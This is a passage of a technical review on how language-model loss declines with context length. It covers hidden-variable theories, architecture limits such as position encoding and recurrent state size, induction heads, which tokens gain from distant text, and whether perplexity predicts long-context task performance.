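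Their C4 curve plots loss by position, and every sample starts within the first hundred characters of its web page. Some of the decline could therefore come from long pages becoming more repetitive toward the end, as lists and comment threads do. On Wikipedia, they split long articles into several samples, so later samples start partway through an article. The loss there also kept falling well beyond 1,000 characters, so increasing repetition is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

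As context grows, OLMo predicts a larger share of tokens with near certainty, and its uncertainty about the rest falls slightly. Each change accounts for about half of the fall in the model's average uncertainty.

### Direct dependence or a hidden topic?

Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without using a language model. They estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one character reduces uncertainty about another d characters later, in bits. To do this, they counted around a billion pairs drawn from 93 different characters, enough to keep chance patterns from hiding a weak signal.

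In both C4 and Wikipedia, mutual information between characters drops steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters and then has a long, weak tail. For C4, the tail falls with distance d as d^(−0.12) over at least a hundredfold range, so characters ten times as far apart have 76% as much mutual information. For Wikipedia, the tail is smaller and seems to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters, in line with the slower decline in loss there.

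One explanation is direct dependence, in which distant words affect the current one however much text lies between them. For instance, a contract may define a term on page 1 and use it on page 40. If such dependence had a maximum range, an ideal predictor would gain nothing from text beyond it. Scheibner and colleagues therefore take the continuing decline as evidence of dependence across nearly 10,000 characters.

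Alternatively, distant words may matter only as evidence about a hidden variable that the whole document shares, such as its topic, author or format. A reader infers this variable more precisely as they read on. Mutual information can't rule this out. For example, if half the pages in a collection are tables of digits and half are prose, any character on a page helps predict every other character on it, at any distance, although none of them affects another.

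In the simplest numerical example, each document is a series of tosses of a coin whose bias differs between documents. After c tosses, a reader who estimates the bias from them has a loss on the next toss about 1/(2c) nats higher than a reader who knows the bias. This excess loss follows a power law with a context exponent of 1. With k separate quantities to learn, the excess is about k/(2c), so the exponent is still 1. An exponent of 0.5 therefore requires documents that keep revealing new things to learn as they get longer.

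Scheibner and colleagues argue that if the loss on web text keeps falling, the entropy left in the text once the hidden variable is known must be below half a bit per character. For English words of average length, that is under 3 bits per word, or a choice among about seven words. Knowing the topic alone can't narrow the options that much, so any plausible hidden-variable account must also include grammar and phrasing.

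Inference about a hidden source can lower loss even on a kind of data the model never trained on. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter transformer without any real text. Each training sequence came from a new, randomly generated program with a hidden state, so the model could predict the sequence only by working out what kind of program had produced it. They then gave it Wikipedia text in six languages. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte, the level of random guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of context.

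The experiment supports inference as a possible cause of a very long decline, but the model had to learn spelling and vocabulary from the context, not just the topic. A model trained on English has already learned most English spelling and vocabulary. On English Wikipedia, OLMo's loss falls below one bit per character within a few thousand characters. So the same kind of text can produce very different curves, depending on what the model learned in training.

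### A theory based on random grammars

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* turns the hidden-variable explanation into a formula and fits it to Scheibner and colleagues' curves. It models text as the output of a grammar whose rules have random weights. Each rule replaces one hidden symbol with two others, or with a word, until the sentence is complete. Sentences from one fixed grammar are independent of each other, so such a grammar alone can't explain why distant text helps prediction.

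The theory therefore gives every document its own version of the grammar, with some rules switched on and others off. The first time a document uses a rule, the reader learns one bit about that document. If the number of different rules seen after c tokens grows as c^a, with a below 1, new rules appear less and less often. The benefit of each further token then shrinks as c^(a−1), so the context exponent is 1 − a.

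| Model | Text | Fitted floor (bits per character) | Context exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | C4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | C4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | C4 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Scheibner and colleagues' own model | C4 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Poetry | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Wikipedia | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The floors in the table come from the paper's values in nats per token. The paper's figures in bits per character appear to be in the wrong order for three of the models, since they give the lowest floor to the model that performed worst.

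The fits follow most of the data closely over several orders of magnitude. However, losses for Qwen and Llama fall faster than a power law at the start and keep falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the predicted curve is nearly flat. The bend in the Wikipedia curve is also sharper than predicted, and the poetry data are irregular at short context.

The misfit at long context matters most because the floor is estimated from that part of the curve. With the constants for OLMo on C4, the theory's leading term puts the loss at 10,000 characters only about 0.01 bits above the floor. That gap is smaller than the noise of about 0.02 bits in the data, which were collected by clicking on points in the published plots. Scheibner and colleagues infer an eventual loss below 0.5 bits from the same curves, while the fit puts it above 0.7 bits. The estimates differ because the theory's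 curve flattens soon after the data end, whereas Scheibner and colleagues assume that the loss keeps falling.

The fits are also weak evidence about grammar. They imply between about 50 and 140 hidden symbols, although the paper's analysis of word frequencies suggests around 10,000. Assuming that each new rule reveals a twentieth of a bit rather than a whole bit raises the number to 10,000 and fits the data just as well. The data support only the general idea that a document keeps revealing new features at a decreasing rate.

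The fitted exponents are also a reason to be cautious about treating b as a property of English. On the same web text, they range from 0.64 to 0.75 across three models whose losses nearly coincide beyond 1,000 characters.

### When the model flattens the curve

A model's position encoding can keep it from using distant text. Llama 2 had this problem beyond about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, until Xiong and colleagues slowed the rotation in its position encoding by raising one constant from 10,000 to 500,000. They also tested a second fix, which scales down the positions in a long text to fit the range used in the original training. On books, slower rotation lowered the average loss by 0.035 nats, and scaling the positions lowered it by 0.032. Since two different fixes led to almost the same loss, position encoding probably accounts for little of the remaining loss.

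Recurrent models such as Mamba face a different limit, the fixed size of the hidden state in which they store everything they have read. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba with a transformer on books, using models with about 1.3 billion parameters. The transformer's loss kept falling at later positions throughout a 32,000-token window, but Mamba's stopped falling after 16,000 tokens. Both models read the same text, so the plateau came from Mamba.

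Sun and colleagues then built recurrent layers whose hidden state is itself a small model. As the layer reads, it trains this inner model on the text, compressing the text into the inner model's weights. With these layers, the loss kept falling to 32,000 tokens, as it did for the transformer. At matched compute, a larger and more flexible inner model did worse at short context and better at long context, as you'd expect if storage space was the bottleneck.

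*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to models with 3 billion parameters and contexts of 128,000 tokens. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, fell further behind full attention as context grew, even though both also had attention over the latest 8,000 tokens. The paper's new method, TTT-E2E, also attends only to the latest 8,000 tokens, but it updates some of the model's weights after every 1,000 tokens. It stayed ahead of full attention by about the same margin at every context length.

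In a smaller experiment in the paper, the amount of storage determined whether the curve kept falling. Tandon and colleagues changed only the amount of storage, by varying how many layers of a 24-layer model the method could update while reading. With one or three layers, the model gained less from longer context than full attention did. With six, it kept pace with full attention, and with twelve it did little better than with six.

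TTT-E2E had lower loss than full attention at every position, which also shows that full attention did not reach the text's minimum anywhere in the window. The advantage came mostly from early tokens and was small near the end. It was present even in the first 1,000 tokens, before TTT-E2E had made any updates, when the two models performed the same calculations with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention's weights have to work for every later position in the window, while TTT-E2E's only have to suit the next stretch of text.

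TTT-E2E improves on full attention most at the early tokens, so its loss curve drops less from start to finish. A model's curve may therefore be steeper only because the model is worse at short context.

Some architectures shift the whole curve instead. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) trained several designs on 4,000-token sequences and then on 32,000-token ones, and compared their losses on books. One design, Sequential 6+6, beat a standard transformer by 0.044, 0.044 and 0.043 nats in three successive position ranges beyond 4,000 tokens. So it lowered the loss without changing how fast the loss fell with context, although each model was trained only once.

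Past the training length, a model's own error can become the largest influence on the curve. *DeciMamba* (2024) reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model has a perplexity of 10.3 at 2,000 tokens, 14.4 at 8,000 (a loss increase of 0.34 nats), 18.4 at 10,000, and above 100 from 20,000 onward. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* links this kind of failure to a training setting, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the curve.

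Recurrent models sometimes do better than transformers at these lengths. *DeciMamba* finds that ordinary transformers trained on similar data perform worse than Mamba beyond their training length. In a test of retrieving a hidden number, a small transformer failed at 4,000 tokens, while a Mamba model of similar size succeeded every time at 8,000. By contrast, the two test-time-training papers found an advantage for attention in models trained at the lengths tested.

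### What agreement between models proves

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* argues that the dataset determines how loss falls with context length, because different classes of model converge on the same curve as training data grows. Three models also agree almost perfectly on C4, which seems to support this view.

But every measured loss is only an upper bound on H(c), so even if many models reach the same loss, we can't tell how far below it H(c) might be. The models that Scheibner and colleagues tested are all transformers trained to predict tokens, largely on web pages, so they could easily miss the same patterns. Even differently built models could do so if they learned from the same text.

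As another check, Scheibner and colleagues compared each model's loss with the uncertainty in its own predictions. The two would be equal for a perfect model. At long context, they nearly matched for three of the four models, while Qwen was overconfident. As Scheibner and colleagues note, a model can match without being perfect. A program that ignored context and always gave each character a probability equal to its usual frequency would match exactly. In Shannon's 27-character alphabet, its uncertainty and loss would both be 4.03 bits per character, about four times the likely entropy of English.

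Scaling laws give a stronger reason to doubt that the models have reached H(c). With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model with a billion parameters has about 0.36 nats per token of avoidable loss from its size alone, or roughly 0.11 bits per character on C4. The same formula predicts that Qwen, with eight times as many parameters as OLMo, should have a loss almost 0.06 bits lower. It doesn't, which suggests that something offset the advantage, perhaps the additional training that turned Qwen into a chat model. If so, the models agree only because two differences cancel out, and their agreement is poor evidence that all three have found the true entropy.

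Whether the loss converges as training data grows is better evidence, because it shows if the error is still shrinking. Scheibner and colleagues saved their own model at intervals during training and found that its loss at short context quickly approached its final value, while its loss at long context improved much more slowly. The loss at short context may therefore be close to the best a given design can achieve, while the loss at long context is still limited by too little training.

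We can also learn about errors by comparing models whose losses differ. When two models predict the same tokens, H(c) contributes equally to both losses, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their errors. For Sequential 6+6 and the transformer, this difference is constant beyond 4,000 tokens. Their errors must therefore change by the same amount as context grows beyond that point, and the simplest explanation is that neither changes much.

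In the Llama 2 Long fits, the 7B model's loss falls about 50% more than the 70B model's between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. Unless the 70B model's error grows with context, at least about a third of the 7B model's decline comes from its own error shrinking. The differences are close to the limit of what the fits can resolve, but they suggest that the curve at long contexts depends partly on the text and partly on the model.

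## Which predictions improve with distant context, and how do models use it?

Thousands of tokens of older text typically lower the average loss by only a few hundredths of a nat, but that average combines a few tokens that gain several nats with many that gain almost nothing. Consider a sentence from page 12 of an invented report on a ferry accident:

> The inspector told the committee that Captain Tornquist had closed the slipway on 9 March, in breach of the Harbour Safety (Winter Operations) Order.

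Suppose that page 1 introduced the captain, gave the date and cited the order by its full title.

| What the earlier text supplies | Tokens it helps to predict | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Local grammar and set phrases | "that", "had", "of" after "in breach" | The previous few words |
| Topic and style | "inspector", "committee", "slipway" | Anywhere in the report |
| Names and facts | "Tornquist", "9 March" | The page that introduced them |
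| A passage to copy | "Safety (Winter Operations) Order" after "Harbour" | An earlier citation of the order |

A model that sees only the last ten tokens could still predict most of the grammatical words, but it would have little chance of predicting the name or the date. A tokenizer would probably split the name into pieces such as "Torn" and "quist". The first piece is hard to predict even with the whole report visible, because several people might have closed the slipway. Once "Torn" has appeared, the name on page 1 makes "quist" almost certain.

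Researchers test what information models use from earlier text by changing that text and measuring how much the loss rises on the tokens that follow. They cut the text off at some distance, shuffle or delete its words, or replace it with unrelated text.

### How far back do predictions reach?

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was then standard, on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia. They then tested the models with only the most recent n tokens of context, varying n from 5 to 1,000. With 150 tokens of newspaper text, or 250 of Wikipedia, perplexity was only 1% higher (0.01 nats of loss) than with all the preceding text. Text more than 50 tokens back did not help the models predict common words, and text more than 10 tokens back did not help them predict determiners such as "the". Text more than 200 tokens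 back still helped them predict rare words.

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that accepts 8,192 tokens. To save computation, most of its layers attend only to nearby text, while the top two can also attend to distant tokens with similar content. On books published before 1919, the average perplexity of tokens near the end of the input stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context.

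Longer context steadily lowered perplexity, up to the full 8,000 tokens, on tokens that had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens earlier. These made up about a tenth of the sample. Predictions of the later pieces of split words, like "quist", improved up to about 5,000 tokens, mostly in novels and other continuous narratives. The model could also continue a simple pattern. In one novel, it predicted the "V" of "Chapter V" from a "Chapter IV" heading 2,300 tokens earlier. When Sun, Krishna and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10.

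The plateau at 2,000 tokens came at least partly from the model, since the transformer in the 2024 comparison with Mamba kept improving on books throughout a 32,000-token window. But most of recent models' correct predictions don't need long context. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected tokens that Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2 7B predicted correctly, with a probability at least 20 percentage points above the next candidate's. They hid all but the last 32 tokens of context, then revealed more until the model again predicted the right token by at least that margin. In government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, with 6,000 to 7,000 tokens before the target, 75–80% of these predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

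That share is only a limited guide to loss, because it leaves out every token that the model got wrong or was unsure about, and the test stops as soon as the right token has a clear lead. More context might still raise the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, which would lower its loss by 0.59 nats. When Vakilian and colleagues compared the model's full set of next-token probabilities instead of its top choice, more of the predictions needed long context, though short context was still enough for many of them.

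### Does the order of distant words matter?

Khandelwal and colleagues gave an LSTM 300 tokens of context and found that shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss. Replacing those words with unrelated text did raise the loss, so the LSTM retained some information about which words had appeared but not about their order.

Deleting the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than 5 tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, or 0.50 nats of loss. Deleting the same number of words at random raised it by only 17%, or 0.16 nats. Beyond 20 tokens, only deleting content words had a sizeable effect.

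Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged that a model never trained on shuffled text may do badly on these tests because the input is strange, even if all the information it needs is still there. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, avoided this problem by training a new model for each change, using the GPT-2 design and about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They gave each model 512 altered tokens followed by up to 512 intact ones, then compared its loss with that of a model given the first 512 tokens intact and a model not given them at all. The table shows how much of the benefit of those first 512 tokens each change removed.

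| Change to the first 512 tokens | Benefit lost, for targets after 0–256 intact tokens | Benefit lost, for targets after 256–512 intact tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Cut into three-word groups and shuffle the groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the previous 512 tokens of the article | 55% | 69% |
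| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |

Word order therefore matters at a distance, at least for transformers. Most of the benefit of distant context depends on which words are near each other, and the order of whole sentences matters little. Topic alone can't explain the benefit, because an earlier part of the same article, usually about the same subject, was a poor substitute for the actual context. The paper's abstract makes word order seem less important than the results do. It lists shuffling words within sentences among changes that remove less than 15% of the usable information, but for the more distant targets, shuffling removed 55%.

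Function words such as "the" and "of" seem to contribute almost nothing at this range. For the more distant targets, the model given only content words did slightly better than the one given every word. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the deletion reduced overfitting. When they made similar deletions only at test time, the loss rose considerably, which confirms that the two kinds of experiment measure different things.

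All these percentages are shares of a small improvement. In O'Connor and Andreas's models, increasing the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%, which is a drop in loss of about 0.04 nats.

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested the effect of word order in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using ten collections of writing and speech from six language families. Barenholtz revealed the text before each target in steps, once in its original order and once with all the revealed words scrambled, and compared how much each additional token helped. The original order still had an advantage at nearly 1,000 tokens, far beyond the LSTM's limit of 50. The advantage per token fell roughly as 1/distance.

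If the advantage declined exactly as 1/distance, tokens 100 to 1,000 back would contribute as much as tokens 10 to 100 back, because there are ten times as many of them. Barenholtz's measurements in perplexity nearly match this, with an average exponent of 1.04. In nats the exponent is 1.18, so the farther band contributes about two thirds as much as the nearer one. In the Llama 2 Long 7B fit, the total gain from the farther band is only about a third of that from the nearer one. If both patterns held for the same text, word order would account for a growing share of the total gain as distance increased.

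That is not established, because Barenholtz changed the word order only at test time and scrambled the nearest words along with the distant ones.

The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of distant word order from that of nearby word order. The scrambled text may also have worsened the models' predictions because they had never trained on anything like it. Retraining a current model on altered text, as O'Connor and Andreas did with a smaller one, would be a better test.

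In one of Barenholtz's controls, perplexity fell as context grew even on sequences of random tokens, with a slope similar to that of real text. As expected, the original order of these tokens had almost no advantage over a scrambled one. This result matters for any curve of loss against context because it shows that a model can adjust to the kinds of tokens it sees even if their order contains no information.

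### Copying and induction heads

LSTMs were poor at copying distant words. Khandelwal and colleagues looked at words whose only earlier occurrences were more than 50 tokens back. Deleting all distant text raised perplexity on these words by 12%, but deleting just the earlier occurrences raised it by only 2%. The network inferred the words mostly from the general subject. Adding a cache, a separate component that stores earlier words and raises their probability in similar contexts, improved predictions of these words most. Without it, their perplexity was 28% higher on newspaper text and 53% higher on Wikipedia.

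Transformers can learn to copy without a separate cache. The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, which works together with an attention head in an earlier layer. In the ferry report, the two would complete the captain's name as follows:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current vector. The vector at "quist" on page 1 now records that "Torn" came before it.
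2. When the model reaches "Torn" on page 12, the induction head computes a query from it. The head's keys describe the predecessor of each earlier token, so the best match is "quist" on page 1.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "quist" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

The rule is that if A was followed by B earlier, B is likely to follow A again. It works for any pair of tokens, including those in an invented name that never appeared in training. An ordinary transformer needs at least two attention layers to apply it, because a head in the later layer uses information that a head in the earlier layer has already moved.

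The rule can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared models' predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name was repeated, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Some attention heads that copy exact sequences also make looser matches. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that attended to the corresponding words in the earlier languages when given the same sentence in English, French and German. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal.

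### What depends on induction heads?

Olsson and colleagues tracked how much lower loss was at the 500th token of context than at the 50th as 34 transformers trained. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. Before then, loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of context.

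Olsson and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention to test whether induction heads caused the jump, since the timing alone doesn't show this. In the first, they changed the model design so that each key was a mixture of the keys for the current token and the previous one, which lets a single layer do the work of both heads. With this change, one-layer models made the jump, which they normally never do, and deeper models made it earlier.

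In the second, they removed attention heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all the 50-to-500-token gain came from induction heads. The result was less conclusive for small models with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and can interact with attention in complicated ways.

Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence there was mainly that the jump and the induction heads appeared together. Even the timing was imprecise, because they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training. They also raised the possibility that models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

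*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) provides some of the missing causal evidence. In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt disabled either induction heads or function-vector heads, which encode the task demonstrated by a set of examples. They disabled each head by replacing its output with its average output. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected the gain from 50 to 500 tokens of context more than disabling function-vector heads did, but the difference was smaller in larger models.

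For tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt, by contrast, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling induction heads did. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. So induction heads matter for the loss curve, but learning a task from examples depends more on function-vector heads. The two kinds are related, since many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads.

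*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a stronger effect on artificial sequences that models had to learn from context. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence about repeated patterns, but natural text offers many other clues.

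To see what models learn with less incentive to copy, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model without counting the loss on any token that completed a pair already present in the window, such as "quist" after "Torn" when "Tornquist" had appeared earlier. These made up 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13% of the time, compared with 94% for a normally trained model. Excluding the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

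The altered model never showed the sudden jump in the 50-to-500-token gain. But on tokens that copying couldn't predict, its gain was statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary model's, and neither model's gain jumped. The jump therefore seems to come mostly from improved copying, while other uses of context develop gradually. The altered model also did about as well on 34 tasks whose answers it couldn't extract from the examples, such as naming a country's capital. Its average accuracy was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model, and it did better when the prompts excluded examples with the same answer as the question.

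The experiment doesn't reliably measure how many nats copying saves. At 5,000 steps, the altered model's loss on ordinary text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. If the whole difference came from the 31.7% of tokens that complete a repeated pair, it would average about 3.4 nats per such token. But many repeated pairs are phrases like "of the", which a model can predict without copying. The altered training also rewarded the model for avoiding repetition, and its accuracy on repeated natural text fell during training. The difference would measure the benefit of copying only if both models were equally likely to repeat earlier text.

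Copying across long distances may take longer to learn. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. This fits with the slow improvement at long context that Scheibner and colleagues saw during training. But real text also contains many nearby repetitions, and a model can learn to copy from those first.

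### How the gain is spread over tokens

Language models make nearly certain next-token predictions mainly when the context is long. With short context, the distribution of OLMo 2 1B's uncertainty has no peak near zero, so Scheibner and colleagues found no sign that local spelling and grammar alone produce near certainty. As context grows, about half of the fall in average uncertainty comes from tokens the model predicts with near certainty, and the rest comes from small improvements on other tokens. The pattern is similar in all the models and kinds of text the researchers tested.

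A small increase in the number of nearly certain tokens noticeably lowers the average loss. If the loss on one token in a hundred falls from 2.5 nats to almost zero, the average falls by about 0.025 nats. The 7B Llama 2 Long model's loss falls by about the same amount when its context doubles from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. Copying is a likely source of this certainty, as with "quist", but the distributions don't show which tokens became nearly certain.

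Context more than 4,096 tokens back greatly improves the prediction of very few tokens. Qiao and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to identify these tokens in 10,000 samples of government reports, most of them about 32,000 tokens long. For 1.42% of tokens, the loss was below 2 nats when the model had the full text and more than 2 nats higher when it had only the nearest 4,096 tokens. The number of such tokens per sample ranged from 6 to 7,127, with a median of 330.

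Each of these tokens gains more than 2 nats, so together they lower the average loss over all tokens by at least 0.028 nats. The corresponding gain in the 7B Llama 2 Long fit is 0.04 nats. The models and texts differ, but fewer than one token in fifty could plausibly account for most of the gain. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) compares the confidence of a short-context and a long-context model. In its worked example, this comparison also identifies one token, the name "Mel", as dependent on distant text.

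Distant text also makes some predictions worse, so the 0.028 nats is not a net gain. In the same government reports, 25.2% of tokens had a loss below 2 nats with the full text but a lower loss with only the nearest 4,096 tokens. Many of these differences may be tiny, since Qiao and colleagues counted any increase in loss from the distant text. Extra context can't raise an ideal predictor's average loss, but it would still raise the loss on some tokens. For example, if the earlier text mentions only Mrs Dursley, "Potter" can become a less likely word after "Mrs".

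## Does lower loss at long context mean better performance on long tasks?

The same drop in average loss can come from large gains on a few tokens or small gains on all of them. Suppose that distant text lowers the loss by 2 nats on 2% of a document's tokens and doesn't change it on the rest. The average loss falls by 0.04 nats, but the model gives each of those tokens 7.4 times the probability it did before, for example 0.74 instead of 0.10. A drop of 0.04 nats on every token gives the same average, but makes each token only 4% more probable. The large gains might mean that the model can now look up a name from page 1, while the small gains probably wouldn't.

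Real text has both kinds of gain. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* tested three models with 2,000 to 64,000 tokens of context. In almost all settings, doubling the context improved predictions for more than 40% of tokens, and it always improved more tokens than it worsened. A gain of a thousandth of a nat counts the same here as a gain of 2 nats, so this result is compatible with the estimate that fewer than one token in fifty could account for most of the benefit in government reports.

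Task scores can also change much faster than loss, because an answer often counts only if all of it is right. If a model gives each token of a five-token answer a probability of 0.80, it produces the whole answer 33% of the time. At 0.95 per token, it does so 77% of the time, though the loss has fallen by only 0.17 nats per token.

### Similar loss, different retrieval

In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 2 7B on 80,000-token sequences, using two mixtures of web pages, books, papers and code. One mixture kept the original document lengths. The other raised the share of documents longer than 4,000 tokens from about 30% to about 70%, without changing the balance between sources.

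At context lengths of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the mixture with more long documents lowered loss by 0.010 nats on web pages, 0.014 on books and 0.044 on Wikipedia, but raised it by 0.002 on code. The average difference, weighted by each source's share of the data, is 0.011 nats, or 0.7% of the loss. Fu and colleagues treat differences below 0.01 as insignificant.

They also ran a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to recite one sentence inserted somewhere in a long essay. The model trained on the original mixture did badly, and the one trained with the recommended recipe, which uses more long documents, did far better. It scored 88.0 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 87.1.

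This difference would barely show up in average loss. If a model's loss is 3 nats lower on each token of a 15-token sentence in a 128,000-token document, the document's average loss falls by about 0.0004 nats, less than a twentieth of the smallest difference that Fu and colleagues count as significant.

Within a single training run, however, loss and retrieval improved together. After 500 million to 1 billion tokens of further training, the model could retrieve sentences fairly well from contexts of up to 80,000 tokens, and after 5 billion, from contexts of up to 128,000. Loss was therefore a reasonable way to track the model's progress, but not to tell which of two training mixtures was better.

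### Scoring the tokens that need distant text

LongPPL, the perplexity on tokens that depend on distant context, is meant to fix the averaging problem. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* after an experiment with LongEval, a test in which a model looks up a number on a named line of a long list. Most of a typical answer only repeats the wording of the question, so they measured loss separately on the number and on the other words. The losses below come from their published perplexities.

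| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy | Loss on the number | Loss on the other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-200K | 2,000 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Yi-6B-200K | 28,000 | 48% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| CLEX-7B-64K | 2,000 | 82% | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| CLEX-7B-64K | 28,000 | 24% | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Accuracy fell by more than half for both models, but the loss on the other words barely changed.

Ordinary documents have no labels showing which tokens are answers, so Fang and colleagues used a strong reference model to find them. They kept a token only if distant text lowered its loss by more than 2 nats and its probability given the full text was above about 0.14. The probability condition removes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full text. On LongEval, the drop in loss alone separated answer tokens from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and adding the probability condition raised this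 to 98.2%. Without the probability condition, LongPPL had almost no correlation with benchmark scores.

Fang and colleagues then compared nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens. They correlated each measure with the models' scores on LongEval and two broader benchmarks, LongBench (which includes question answering and summarization) and RULER (artificial retrieval and tracking tasks). Since lower perplexity is better, a useful measure should have a correlation close to −1.

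| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL, tokens chosen by Qwen2 72B | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, tokens chosen by Llama 3.1 8B | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |

The contrast is large, but the comparison was unfair to ordinary perplexity. The five models built on Llama 2 or Mistral have small vocabularies, and their perplexities were 3.67 to 4.47. The other four have larger vocabularies, which tend to raise perplexity per token, and their perplexities were 4.97 to 5.42. The ranking by ordinary perplexity therefore partly reflected the models' tokenizers. Tokenizers don't explain the whole contrast, because FILM-7B had the highest ordinary perplexity of the five small-vocabulary models but the second-lowest LongPPL of all nine.

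With only nine models, the correlations are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation with RULER is about −0.97 to −0.40 for LongPPL and −0.43 to 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

LongPPL also depends on which model selects the tokens. When each of the nine models selected its own tokens, eight had nearly the same LongPPL, between 1.64 and 1.75. This is probably because a model with poor long-range retrieval selects only the few distant references it can already use, and then does well on them.

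A training experiment gives more direct evidence that these tokens matter. Fang and colleagues changed the training loss to give more weight to tokens that were easier to predict with distant context. After 200 steps of training on books, Llama 2 7B scored 46% on LongEval with this loss and 24% with the ordinary one. Its RULER scores were 49.7 and 42.7, respectively. The gain on LongBench was only 1.3 points, and each step took about 80% longer. The change made almost no difference to Mistral 7B's RULER score.

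### When perplexity does track performance

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity on short texts reliably predicts performance on short tasks, but the relationship is much weaker for long texts and tasks. For example, *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which has a 4,096-token window, had about the same perplexity as models with much longer windows. We would expect this from the Llama 2 Long 7B curve, where limiting context to 4,096 tokens raises perplexity by only about 4%, even on a 32,768-token document.

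Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on the other side in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*. They suspected that earlier comparisons had mixed up the effects of long-context methods with differences between base models and training data. They therefore used every method to extend the same Llama 2 7B model from a window of 4,000 tokens to 32,000, with the same billion tokens for any further training. Perplexity on books and mathematical texts correlated strongly with task performance for models fine-tuned with exact attention, but less consistently for methods that approximate attention by skipping some of the earlier text.

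Loss may not predict task scores, though, even when models share a base model and data. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 models with about 7 billion parameters on the same data, with the same tokenizer and learning-rate schedule. They varied four design choices: how the model normalizes its vectors, whether query heads share keys and values, whether some layers attend only to nearby text, and whether pretraining used 4,096-token or 8,192-token sequences. They then trained every model on another 10 billion tokens in 64,000-token sequences.

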